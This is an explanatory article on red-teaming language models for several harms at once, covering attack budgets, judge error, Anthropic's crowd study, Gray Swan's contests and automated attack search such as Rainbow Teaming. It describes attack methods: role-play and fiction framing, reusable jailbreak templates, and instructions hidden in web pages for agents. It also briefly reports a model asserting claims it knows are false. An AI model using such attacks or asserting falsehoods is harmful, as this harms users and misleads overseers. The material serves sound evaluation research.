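# Red teaming AI models for several kinds of harm at once: budgets, coverage and rare failures

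## What it means to test several harms on one budget

Red teaming means trying to make an AI model behave harmfully to find and measure its failures. The attackers may be crowd workers, specialists in biology or computer security, members of the public, or other AI models that write attacks automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, lists red teaming and fixed benchmarks as common ways to assess risk. The advantage of red teaming is that testers can adapt to the system they are testing. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access to the system or few resources.

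Testing resources are always short because there are many harms to test for. A general-purpose chatbot might insult people, leak a home address, coach a fraudster or give real help to someone building a chemical weapon. A tester with a budget of a thousand messages has to divide them among these harms, so using more on fraud leaves fewer for weapons.

### A simple test

Suppose a company wants to know how readily its chatbot reveals private people's addresses and phone numbers. Testers send it 1,000 messages meant to extract such details. A reader goes through the replies and marks 50 as privacy violations.

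Privacy violations are the *harm category*, meaning a class of forbidden behaviour. Each message is an *attempt*, the reader is the *judge*, and each of the 50 bad replies is a *break*. The *attack success rate* is breaks divided by attempts, which is 5% here. The *budget* is 1,000 attempts, but a budget can also be measured in money, computing or expert hours.

That 5% depends heavily on how the testers count attempts. An attempt can be a single message or a whole conversation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies usually report the share of *goals* reached, where a goal is one harmful request and the attacker may get many tries at it. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, the number allowed in one well-known study. The team also sent 160 plain requests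 to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, fifty times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a break. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for single tries of the same requests, so the higher figure does not reflect a better attack.

Repeating a prompt can still be useful, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the verdict from a single try differed from the majority verdict over twenty tries on about 7.5% of prompts. Using three tries per prompt reduced the disagreement to 5% but required three times as much testing.

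The judge makes mistakes as well. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

observed rate = (share of real breaks the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless replies it flags × (1 − true rate)).

Llama Guard 4, a model that Meta built to classify messages as safe or unsafe, can serve as such a judge. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, it catches 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones. If the true failure rate is 5%, the observed rate would be 0.69 × 5% + 0.11 × 95%, or about 13.9%, and about three out of four recorded "breaks" would be false alarms. The error rates come from Meta's own test set and would differ in another test. A larger budget would make the estimate of the observed rate more precise, but would not correct for the judge's errors.

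The classifier's error probably also differs across harms. According to the model card, judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts that the classifier lacks. The same test can therefore produce different measured failure rates for two categories whose true rates are equal.

### What a harm list leaves out

Llama Guard also shows how a harm list is used. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation gives fourteen categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice (medical, legal or financial), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. The judge's prompt contains this list and the conversation. The judge answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the codes of the categories violated. Thirteen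 of the categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added code interpreter abuse. Red teamers borrow such lists. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), for example, takes its risk categories from an earlier Llama Guard.

A test that uses a list like this can find only the harms on it. A convincing fake news report of an earthquake fits none of the fourteen categories, so an attack that produces one would probably be labelled "safe", and more attempts would not change that. Developers can add to the list, but only harms that somebody has already thought of.

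The small classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups twelve MLCommons hazards into seven categories and deliberately leaves out elections and disinformation, on the grounds that this part of the standard is still unstable. That is a sensible engineering decision, but a red team using the classifier as its judge would record no election failures, even if the model produced them.

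Several tests combined can still miss most types of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) lays out a grid of attack types and checks which cells the standard benchmarks fill. The three main benchmarks it examines do not overlap, yet together they cover at most 25% of the grid. Adding three more benchmarks still leaves the row for service disruption empty.

A listed category can also go untested if its prompts are poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set with ten prompts for each of sixteen categories. The study behind the set had reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" and treated this as a striking failure of OpenAI's models. But they found that only one of the ten political prompts clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

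Large developers now run many separate evaluations rather than one test with one list of harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, election integrity, malicious use of coding agents, influence campaigns and biological weapons, among others. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with instructions to assert low-harm claims it knows to be false, a behavior for which Llama Guard has no code.

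### A thousand attempts divided by ten

Now suppose the judge is perfect and the list is complete. Chance remains. Another thousand messages of the same kind would not have produced exactly 50 breaks, and a confidence interval expresses how far the observed rate may sit from the true one. For a proportion, the usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts. With p = 5% and n = 1,000 the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the chatbot's true rate plausibly lies between 3.6% and 6.4%.

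The company then asks for ten harm categories on the same budget, which leaves 100 attempts for each. If a category again shows 5%, the margin is about 4.3 points, and the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so a tenth of the attempts makes it about three times as wide. Getting all ten categories back to a margin of 1.4 points would take 10,000 attempts. With Llama Guard's fourteen categories, the same budget leaves 71 attempts for each, and the margin at a 5% rate is 5.1 points, which is larger than the rate itself.

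Comparisons between categories are even less certain than the individual rates. If one category shows 5 breaks in 100 attempts and another shows 10, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7.3, so the two categories may well be equally weak. At 1,000 attempts each, the same two rates would be clearly different.

The pooled figure shows none of this. Fifty breaks in 1,000 attempts still give an overall rate of 5% with a margin of roughly 1.4 percentage points, however many categories the test covers. That margin is respectable, but the rate describes a mix of categories that the tester chose. Whether such an average means anything depends on how the categories are weighted, which is a separate problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes a related point, insisting on treating each sub-task separately because results from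 different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution. A large test overall therefore does not guarantee a reliable estimate for each sub-task.

They also show that the simple formula is too optimistic for small tests. In their simulations with 100 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927. For 5 breaks in 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 2.2% to 11.2%, extending further above the observed rate than below it. For 8 breaks in 10, it runs from 49% to 94%, and ten prompts in a category can't establish much more than that. When there are no breaks, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved the model safe, so that case needs separate bounds.

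These calculations also assume that attempts are independent. A hundred rewordings of one trick tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than a hundred unrelated attacks.

### Automated attacks and the two meanings of "multi-objective"

One way to run more tests on a fixed budget is to make each test cheaper. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the harmful answers. Human testers had been expensive, which limited both the number and the variety of tests. The stated aim was diverse test cases that would "catch diverse failure modes and maximize test coverage".

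The first run produced half a million questions. The chatbot, built on a model called Gopher, gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The success rate rose above 40%, but the questions now concentrated on one weakness, with 78% containing the word "invisible" in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

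In the same paper, the researchers tested several harms, one after another. For leaks of training data, they ran a different check over the replies they already had and found 1,709 leaks. Scoring old attempts for a second harm is about the easiest way to add coverage, although questions written for one harm may not test another well. For contact details, they wrote new questions. The 100,000 questions aimed at phone numbers produced 3,206 replies containing a number. Only 479 of the 2,790 distinct numbers appeared in the training data, so many of these apparent failures may have been invented numbers. Because attempts took so few resources, the researchers hardly had to choose between harms.

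People use "multi-objective" red teaming to mean two things, and these experiments contain both. In the first, the objectives are harms, and the tester wants results on offensive language, leaked data and phone numbers. In the second, a single search has to find attacks that succeed, cover the list of harms, differ from one another, and read like something a real user might write. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) is multi-objective in this second sense. So is *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which caps the number of attack prompts and requires them to reach every threat category. Many variants of one jailbreak would not meet that requirement, even if they all succeeded.

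The goals of an attack search, such as success and variety, conflict with each other. When *RedTopic* (2025) added a reward for varied topics to two earlier attack methods, both produced more varied attacks but succeeded less often. "Multi-objective" can mean testing for several harms or pursuing several such goals, and coverage relates to both because it measures how much of the harm list a search has reached. A search for varied, realistic attacks that elicit hate speech alone is multi-objective only in the second sense, while a fixed questionnaire with a hundred prompts for each of ten harms is multi-objective only in the first.

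### Three purposes for the same budget

How to divide a budget depends on the tester's goal. Testers commonly want to find as many failures as possible, measure how often the model fails in each category of harm, or discover kinds of failure that nobody had listed.

If the model fails on 20% of attempts in one of the ten categories and 5% in each of the other nine, splitting the same 1,000 attempts evenly should yield about 65 breaks, while putting them all into the weak category should yield about 200. The second approach may be better for a developer collecting examples to train the model against, at least until the examples start to repeat, but it leaves the other nine categories untested.

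To measure harm rates, evaluators must make attempts in every category, including those where breaks are rare. They must also keep the method of attack fixed, because the success rate depends as much on the attack as on the model. The success rate against the Gopher chatbot was 3.7% or more than 40%, depending on who wrote the questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing and the budget they used, including the number of attempts and retries. It cites a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which ten times the budget improved the model's performance by up to 59%, with no sign of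 levelling off.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that both estimates a model's overall failure rate and finds individual failures. The system uses other models' past results to predict how likely the new model is to fail each possible test, and how uncertain that prediction is. To estimate the failure rate, it picks the test that would most reduce the uncertainty of the estimate, whether or not a failure is likely. To find failures, it considers only tests the model will probably fail and prefers those with the most uncertain predictions. Its estimates came within one percentage point of the true rate with 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods. This advantage depends on good records of past results. When a benchmark had no earlier results, the system beat random sampling on only six of nine datasets. The failure-finding experiments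 used mathematics and reasoning questions, so they don't show how well that method would work on harms.

Discovery requires testing areas nobody has examined yet. Some attempts should fall outside the list altogether, and a person should read the replies. One good example is enough for this use of red teaming, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof" and exempt from most of their demands on measurement. In the Gopher experiments, Perez and colleagues had the attacking model generate 10,000 groups of people, beyond the 31 protected groups they had written down, to find out which ones the chatbot insulted. The generated groups included "Gnomes" and "people who like brunch", but the search also showed that the chatbot often spoke offensively about majority groups such as white men.

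## Competitions in which testers choose the harm: Anthropic in 2022 and Gray Swan in 2026

The simplest way to divide a testing budget among harms is to let the testers do it. In 2022 Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models and left the choice of topic almost entirely to them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 38,961 attacks that resulted. Anthropic published the attacks along with its instructions and pay rates, so the study is a good record of how testers divide their effort among harms when they choose for themselves.

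### Anthropic's crowd

Of the 324 testers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Both groups had to talk with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They saw a short list of example topics but could ignore it. Anthropic asked them to keep to one topic per conversation, avoid obvious profanity and write down beforehand what they planned to try. It also encouraged them to pick only topics they could tolerate, because reading harmful text can distress people.

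An attempt in this study is a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of catching a bad reply. The researchers let testers decide what "harmful" meant. Anthropic also used these choices to train a scoring model, which gives worse replies a lower "harmlessness score". The researchers therefore had two measures of each attack: the tester's own rating of its success, from 0 to 4, and the lowest harmlessness score of any reply in the conversation. By their own ratings, testers succeeded about 35% of the time.

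The testers did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. The models came in four types, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The plain type was given one sample conversation to imitate, and the prompted type was given fourteen, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection-sampling type wrote sixteen replies and showed the tester the two with the best harmlessness scores. The last type was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write replies that score well.

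The best-known result is that larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other three types of model showed no trend with size. But this pattern appears only in the harmlessness scores, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to maximize. The testers' own ratings are the more independent check, and they showed no clear trend with size.

The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack overall. The researchers thought this was partly because those models gave evasive answers. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which surprised the team because the same prompt had reduced toxic output in its earlier tests. Those tests used a fixed set of questions, but the human testers could adapt their attacks, and they got around the prompt.

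### Where the attacks went

Anthropic planned how many attempts each model would get, but not how many each harm would get. The largest prompted model received 17,739 attempts, or 46% of the total, because those conversations supplied the training data for the scoring model. The other eleven models received between 1,151 and 3,081 each.

Anthropic had reviewers tag 1,000 of the conversations with up to two of twenty topics each, to see which harms the crowd had chosen. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse came up less often. The instructions probably explain some of this, because they asked for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and insults are the obvious place to start. They also let people avoid distressing topics,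 which is the right way to treat workers but leads to fewer attempts at some of the gravest harms.

Pay also affected the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned the same for a set of five conversations whether or not their attacks worked, so the quickest attacks paid the most per hour. Some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the target group and the first letter of the insult, which adds attempts but little information.

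About 80% of the attacks came from around 50 people, so the mix of harms largely reflects what those people chose to try. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences in the testers' skill could explain their results and found that the comparison between models still held. Their correction for skill doesn't address the influence of this small group on the mix of harms.

Three reviewers also judged whether each of the 1,000 attacks had succeeded. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa among the original tester and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Leaving out the tester raised it to 0.55 at most. Some attacks also needed an expert judge, and Anthropic didn't know whether anyone in its crowd could tell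 working bomb instructions from useless ones.

### The Hazard Hunt of November 2026

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs this kind of testing as a public contest with cash prizes. It counted 631 participants and 100,000 attempts against 25 models in its first contest, in autumn 2024. The Hazard Hunt, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, was far larger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that also carries the company's own benchmark results, lists 4,508 testers, 26 models, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks. An attempt here is one message from a user, a much smaller unit than the whole conversations Anthropic counted.

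The break rate was 2.8% per attempt. In total, 1,179 testers, or 26%, managed at least one break, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of working, a tester would have about a 26% chance of at least one break after 11 messages, and practically everyone would have succeeded at the actual average of around 1,260 messages per tester. So the messages, the skill or both must have been very unevenly spread.

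The success rate per message falls when beginners send many hopeless messages. It also falls when an attack needs a long conversation, because every message before the successful one counts as a failure. The share of testers who succeed depends on who signs up and how long they keep trying. A company worried about one determined expert needs a different measure, such as how many messages or hours a skilled attacker typically takes to succeed.

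The rates also varied by model. Among the 24 that Gray Swan ranked, they ranged from 0.3% per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Chance can't explain this gap. If the messages were split evenly, each model received about 219,000, and the random error on a rate of 0.3% would be only about 0.02 percentage points, or somewhat more if many messages were copies.

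The rates are harder to interpret for any particular harm. The headline figures rank models, but they aren't broken down by harm and don't include the prizes or a limit on attempts. Suppose testers sent a model 99,000 messages about a harm that is easy to defend against and succeeded 0.2% of the time, then sent 1,000 about a neglected harm and succeeded 10% of the time. The combined rate would be about 0.3%, which would hide the model's serious weakness on the neglected harm.

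### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan ran an earlier contest with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were AI agents, meaning models that can use tools such as databases and online shops. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with a simulated agent and a specific behaviour that the agent's rules forbade. In one, the agent is a shopping assistant that has information showing its user is 14, and the tester tries to make it buy a gun. AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and experts from the British institute and its American counterpart heard appeals.

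Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and produced over 62,000 breaks. Every model failed repeatedly, and testers broke all 44 behaviours. Dividing breaks by attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by sessions. The two rates are consistent if sessions averaged three or four attempts. Comparing the 12.7% with the Hazard Hunt's 2.8% would therefore make safety seem to have improved greatly, when most of the difference comes from the change of unit.

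The results by category, which are also per session, are more informative than the total. In a direct attack the tester writes to the agent, while in an indirect attack the tester hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page.

| Category | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
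| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Adopting conflicting objectives | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The ranking of harms in the last column partly reflects which attacks the testers chose. Confidentiality had the highest overall rate, but prohibited actions had the lowest rate under direct attack and the highest under indirect attack, so their overall rate depends heavily on how often testers used each route. If testers had split their attacks evenly between the two routes and the rates had stayed the same, the overall rates would have been 20.5% for prohibited actions and 18.8% for confidentiality, reversing their order.

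### How prizes and copied attacks divide the budget

Those decisions depended on the prizes, which totalled $171,800 in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Leaderboards for the most breaks offered $86,000, and a tester could score on them only once for each behaviour on each model. Another $45,000 went into pools divided equally among breaks, and $25,800 went to $300 bounties for the first person to break all of a week's behaviours on a given model. The last two prizes were $10,000 for people who caught agents refusing harmless requests and $5,000 for newcomers. The rules banned automated tools and mentioned no cap on attempts.

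Scoring each behaviour only once per model was a sensible rule. It discouraged contestants from repeating a trick that had already worked, as some of Anthropic's workers had done, and pushed them on to the next behaviour or model. But every break scored the same, regardless of difficulty or severity, so a contestant who wanted money would collect the easy breaks across all the models first. The bounties rewarded finishing the list, but only for one person per model each week, so anyone far behind the leaders had little reason to persist with the hardest behaviours.

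Contestants also reused their own attacks. The rules didn't prevent this, though they forbade sharing attacks until 30 days after the contest. The researchers searched for nearly identical successful messages aimed at different behaviours and found groups of them that worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

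Reusing such a template is the easiest way for a contestant to cover the list, so breaks in several categories may all reflect one weakness. The 22 models and 44 behaviours make 968 pairs, so the 62,000 breaks average about 64 per pair and can't all be separate discoveries. Reuse can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated its break rate. By then, contestants presumably had weeks of tested attacks to try on it.

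The organizers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one try per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Contestants can therefore reach high coverage by reusing old attacks, without much new thinking.

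Paying only for success also lowers the cost of each attempt. The 2025 prize money was roughly 35 cents per session, whereas Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on its crowd, or about $1.50 per conversation. Most contestants in such a competition earn nothing, so the organizer has little power to keep them working on a harm they find too hard or too dull.

Organizers can change what the prizes reward. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* rules, written for an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, offered four $250 prizes for quality and creativity instead of speed. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes an earlier DEF CON contest that asked for major flaws in a model rather than one-off tricks, and gave its grand prize to the best single submission. Both designs favour careful investigation over a long list of easy breaks, but they produce too few attempts to estimate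 a failure rate.

Money can also steer testers towards one harm or one route of attack, while harms without a sponsor depend on volunteers who are curious about them. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 for work on hacking computer networks through coding agents. In October 2026 the company launched a $300,000 contest limited to indirect attacks on agents, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

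### Is open choice worth its cost?

Open choice is useful because people try things no planner listed. Anthropic's testers produced a small cluster of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation and another about animal abuse. The reviewers also often used the tag "Other", which shows that the list of tags was incomplete, even though the team had built its twenty tags from published lists of harms, industry moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in the same data.

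Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, which is aimed at AI companies, similarly argues that more than 23,000 people think differently from any internal team. This is advertising, but the argument has some merit. Kahn reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, who would not be an obvious hire for a safety team. With many testers, a company can also see which failures only one person found, which gives a hint of how many nobody found.

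Crowds also miss some kinds of attack. Anthropic's models had learned from computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks asking for malicious programs. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character. The released data contained no attacks of that kind, although the crowd had held 7,871 conversations with RLHF models. The researchers could have suggested code as a topic, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and they admitted that they didn't know how much guidance to give.

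Success rates are also very uncertain for harms that testers rarely choose. The researchers found a cluster of 916 attacks seeking personal information, about 2% of the total. If these were distributed across the models like the other attacks, the 13-billion-parameter rejection-sampling model would have received about 30 of them. At a success rate of 35%, the margin of error for 30 attempts is 17 percentage points, compared with less than 3 points for all 1,263 attacks on that model.

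More attempts would narrow that margin but would not fix the problem that testers choose their own harms. Attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded more often than the other common kinds, perhaps because the models were weaker there or perhaps because the people who chose that topic were better attackers. Anthropic's comparison between models is reasonably fair because it assigned testers to models at random. It did not assign harms at random, so the comparison between harms could reflect the testers as much as the models.

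Ganguli and colleagues suggest letting testers choose their attacks but also giving them a list of attack types they must cover. The 2025 contest partly did this, since the organizers wrote the 44 behaviours and contestants chose among them. A stricter version would assign testers at random to a minimum number of attempts on every harm and let them use the rest as they liked.

If attacks succeed 35% of the time, measuring that rate to within 5 points takes about 350 attempts per harm on each model. For Anthropic's twenty topics and twelve models, that minimum comes to 84,000 conversations, more than twice what the company collected, and it doesn't include any in which testers choose the topic. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up a test of an agent takes more expertise than fooling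 a chatbot did. An evaluator who wants a reliable success rate for every harm would probably have to test fewer models or automate much of the attacking.

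## Automated search over a grid of harms and attack styles: Rainbow Teaming and its successors

Automated attackers can make enough attempts to cover every harm on a list, but they don't do so by default. When Perez and colleagues rewarded an attacking model only for drawing offensive replies, most of its questions became variations on one idea. Later researchers responded by giving each combination of harm and attack style its own cell in a grid and directing the search towards cells where it had found little.

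### Why rewarding success alone narrows the search

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) states the usual objective for training an attacking model:

maximize the average of R(y) over the attacks y that the model writes,

where R(y) is the average harmfulness score, between 0 and 1, of the target's replies to y. Nothing in this formula depends on which harm the reply involves or on what the attacker has already tried. Suppose one privacy attack scores 0.9 and one weapons attack scores 0.6. Each use of the weapons attack lowers the average, so the best policy is to send the privacy attack forever.

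Training also favours the attacks that work first. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used a common training method in which the attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request and learns from the differences in their success, so it learns nothing if all 16 fail. At the start, the attacker could learn from only 39% of these groups of 16, so the hard requests had little influence on it.

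Tava repeated the training three times, rewarding only success. First-try success on 26 requests rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Meanwhile, the attacks written for any one request grew more alike, and the average distance between numerical representations of their text fell by 37–39%. Attacks framed as fiction or a thought experiment made up none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, but 63% of the 5,616 successes near the end of training. This framing accounted for 79% of one trained attacker's last successes and 32% of another's, so a team that trained only one attacker could easily mistake that attacker's most common method for the target's main weakness.

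Tava's attackers had to work through a fixed list of requests, so only their methods could become less varied. An attacker that picks its own harms can also end up covering fewer of them. In an extreme case, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the reward for variety from an attacker aimed at GPT-3, and 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. Rewarding varied wording does not fully prevent repetition. *RedTopic* found that an attacker with such a reward kept writing about assassins.

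Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, changed the target model instead. They periodically trained it to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarted the attacker, which had to find different ones. The resulting attacks succeeded 31% of the time against a model trained on an older method's attacks, while the older method's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time in the reverse test. This approach suits a developer who wants training data, but an evaluator would have to check the later attacks on the original model, because the search found them on a retrained copy.

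### How Rainbow Teaming fills its grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) leaves the target unchanged but has the search keep the best attack of each kind, rather than the best attack overall. This is called *quality-diversity search*, and the paper's version builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015. For each description z, the search looks for the attack x with the highest score f(x) among attacks whose description d(x) equals z.

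In the main experiments z is a pair, such as criminal planning and role play. Ten harm categories and ten attack styles make a grid of 100 cells, and each cell stores one attack. After some initial attacks, the program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored attack at random as the parent, and a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose stored attacks work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the destination's harm, then its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the parent.
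3. The target answers the new attack. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the destination's current attack produced.
4. The new attack replaces the old one if its answer is more harmful. If the cell was empty, the new attack goes in whether or not it worked.

The three-by-three grid below shows the effect with invented harmfulness scores. A score above 0.5 counts as a break, and the arrows mark changes over two rounds.

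| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Harm B | 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.7 | empty |
| Harm C | 0.2 | empty → 0.6 | 0.1 |

In the first round, the program picks the strong attack in A1 as the parent and the empty cell C2 as the destination. The rewritten attack scores 0.6 and fills the cell. In the second round, this new attack is the parent and B2 is the destination. The style already fits, so the program only has to change the harm. The result scores 0.7 and replaces the old attack in B2, which scored 0.1. If it had scored 0.05, the program would have discarded it, and the grid would have kept no record of the attempt.

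The two attempts raised the number of broken cells from one to three. A search rewarded only for success would probably have used both on A1. Eight of the nine cells now hold an attack, so coverage is 89% counting every cell that holds an attack and 33% counting only broken cells.

The choice of destination also determines how the budget is divided. It sends attempts where attacks are failing rather than to categories that have produced breaks before. The drawback is that a cell where the target really is safe will keep attracting attempts until the budget runs out, because the program has no way to distinguish it from a difficult one.

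After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked against Meta's small models Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the rates cover only the attacks left in the grid and leave out attempts that failed during the search. They therefore can't be compared with the 2.8% in Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, which counted every message.

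Versions of the program that wrote each attack from scratch, or varied attacks only within their own cell, did worse than the version that reused attacks across cells. But too much reuse can make the attacks alike. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check for similarity between each new attack and its parent, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, while a measure of shared wording among the stored attacks rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. The search had copied effective prompts into many cells, so the grid was fuller but held fewer distinct findings.

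### Training a specialist for each part of the grid

Rainbow Teaming produces a collection of finished messages, while *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains attacking models that can write new messages for any cell of its grid. The grid has 154 cells, combining Llama Guard's fourteen harms with eleven attack styles, one of which is a plain request with no trick.

Four attackers, all built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, share the grid. Each handles two or three styles across all fourteen harms, because a style usually carries over easily from one harm to another. Training lasts 5,000 steps, and every 400 steps the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the ones it already produces most. The program also keeps a separate store of past attacks for every cell, so that attacks on easy harms can't crowd the others out of the training data.

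The reward depends on the cell that the program asked for. For harm c and style s it is the average, over the target's replies, of

P(reply violates c) × P(attack has style s) × P(reply is unsafe).

An attack that is certain to draw an unsafe reply, with a 90% chance of matching the target style but only a 10% chance of matching the target harm, would earn 0.09. An attack with a 60% chance of drawing an unsafe reply and a 90% chance of matching each target would earn 0.49. The attacker therefore gains more from moderate success with the target harm and style than from reliably drawing unsafe replies about a different harm.

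The researchers compared this design with two others. The first was REINFORCE, a standard training method, which rewarded harmful replies and penalized drifting too far from the original model. The second came from an earlier paper. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses GFlowNets, which train an attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so that second-best attacks still appear. All three methods had the same number of training steps and evaluations. The table shows the share of the 154 cells each method filled, by target model.

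| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| GFlowNets | 81% | 75% | 79% |
| Four specialists | 97% | 99% | 97% |

On all three targets, the attacker trained with REINFORCE filled fewer cells than the model it started from. This is good evidence that the reward itself causes the narrowing, since the starting model could already fill more.

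The specialists' near-perfect coverage should be interpreted with care, because a cell counts as filled even if the attack in it failed. The researchers also report a QD-score, which is the sum of the harmfulness scores of all the cells, with a maximum of 154. On Llama it was 101.3 for the specialists, 89.0 for GFlowNets and 64.4 for REINFORCE. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives averages of about 0.68, 0.71 and 0.72. The specialists scored highest on Llama because they filled more cells, although their attacks were slightly weaker on average. The same was true on Gemma, but on Qwen the specialists also had the highest average.

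Llama Guard supplied both the training reward and the final harmfulness scores, so an attacker that learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would score higher on both. Rainbow Teaming's results suggest that such mistakes matter. In a separate experiment on cybersecurity, an automatic judge marked every cell as broken for all four targets, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94% of the attacks. In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard found successes on 41 of the requests, but a stricter classifier found them on only 7.

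### AutoRedClaw and the grid for agents

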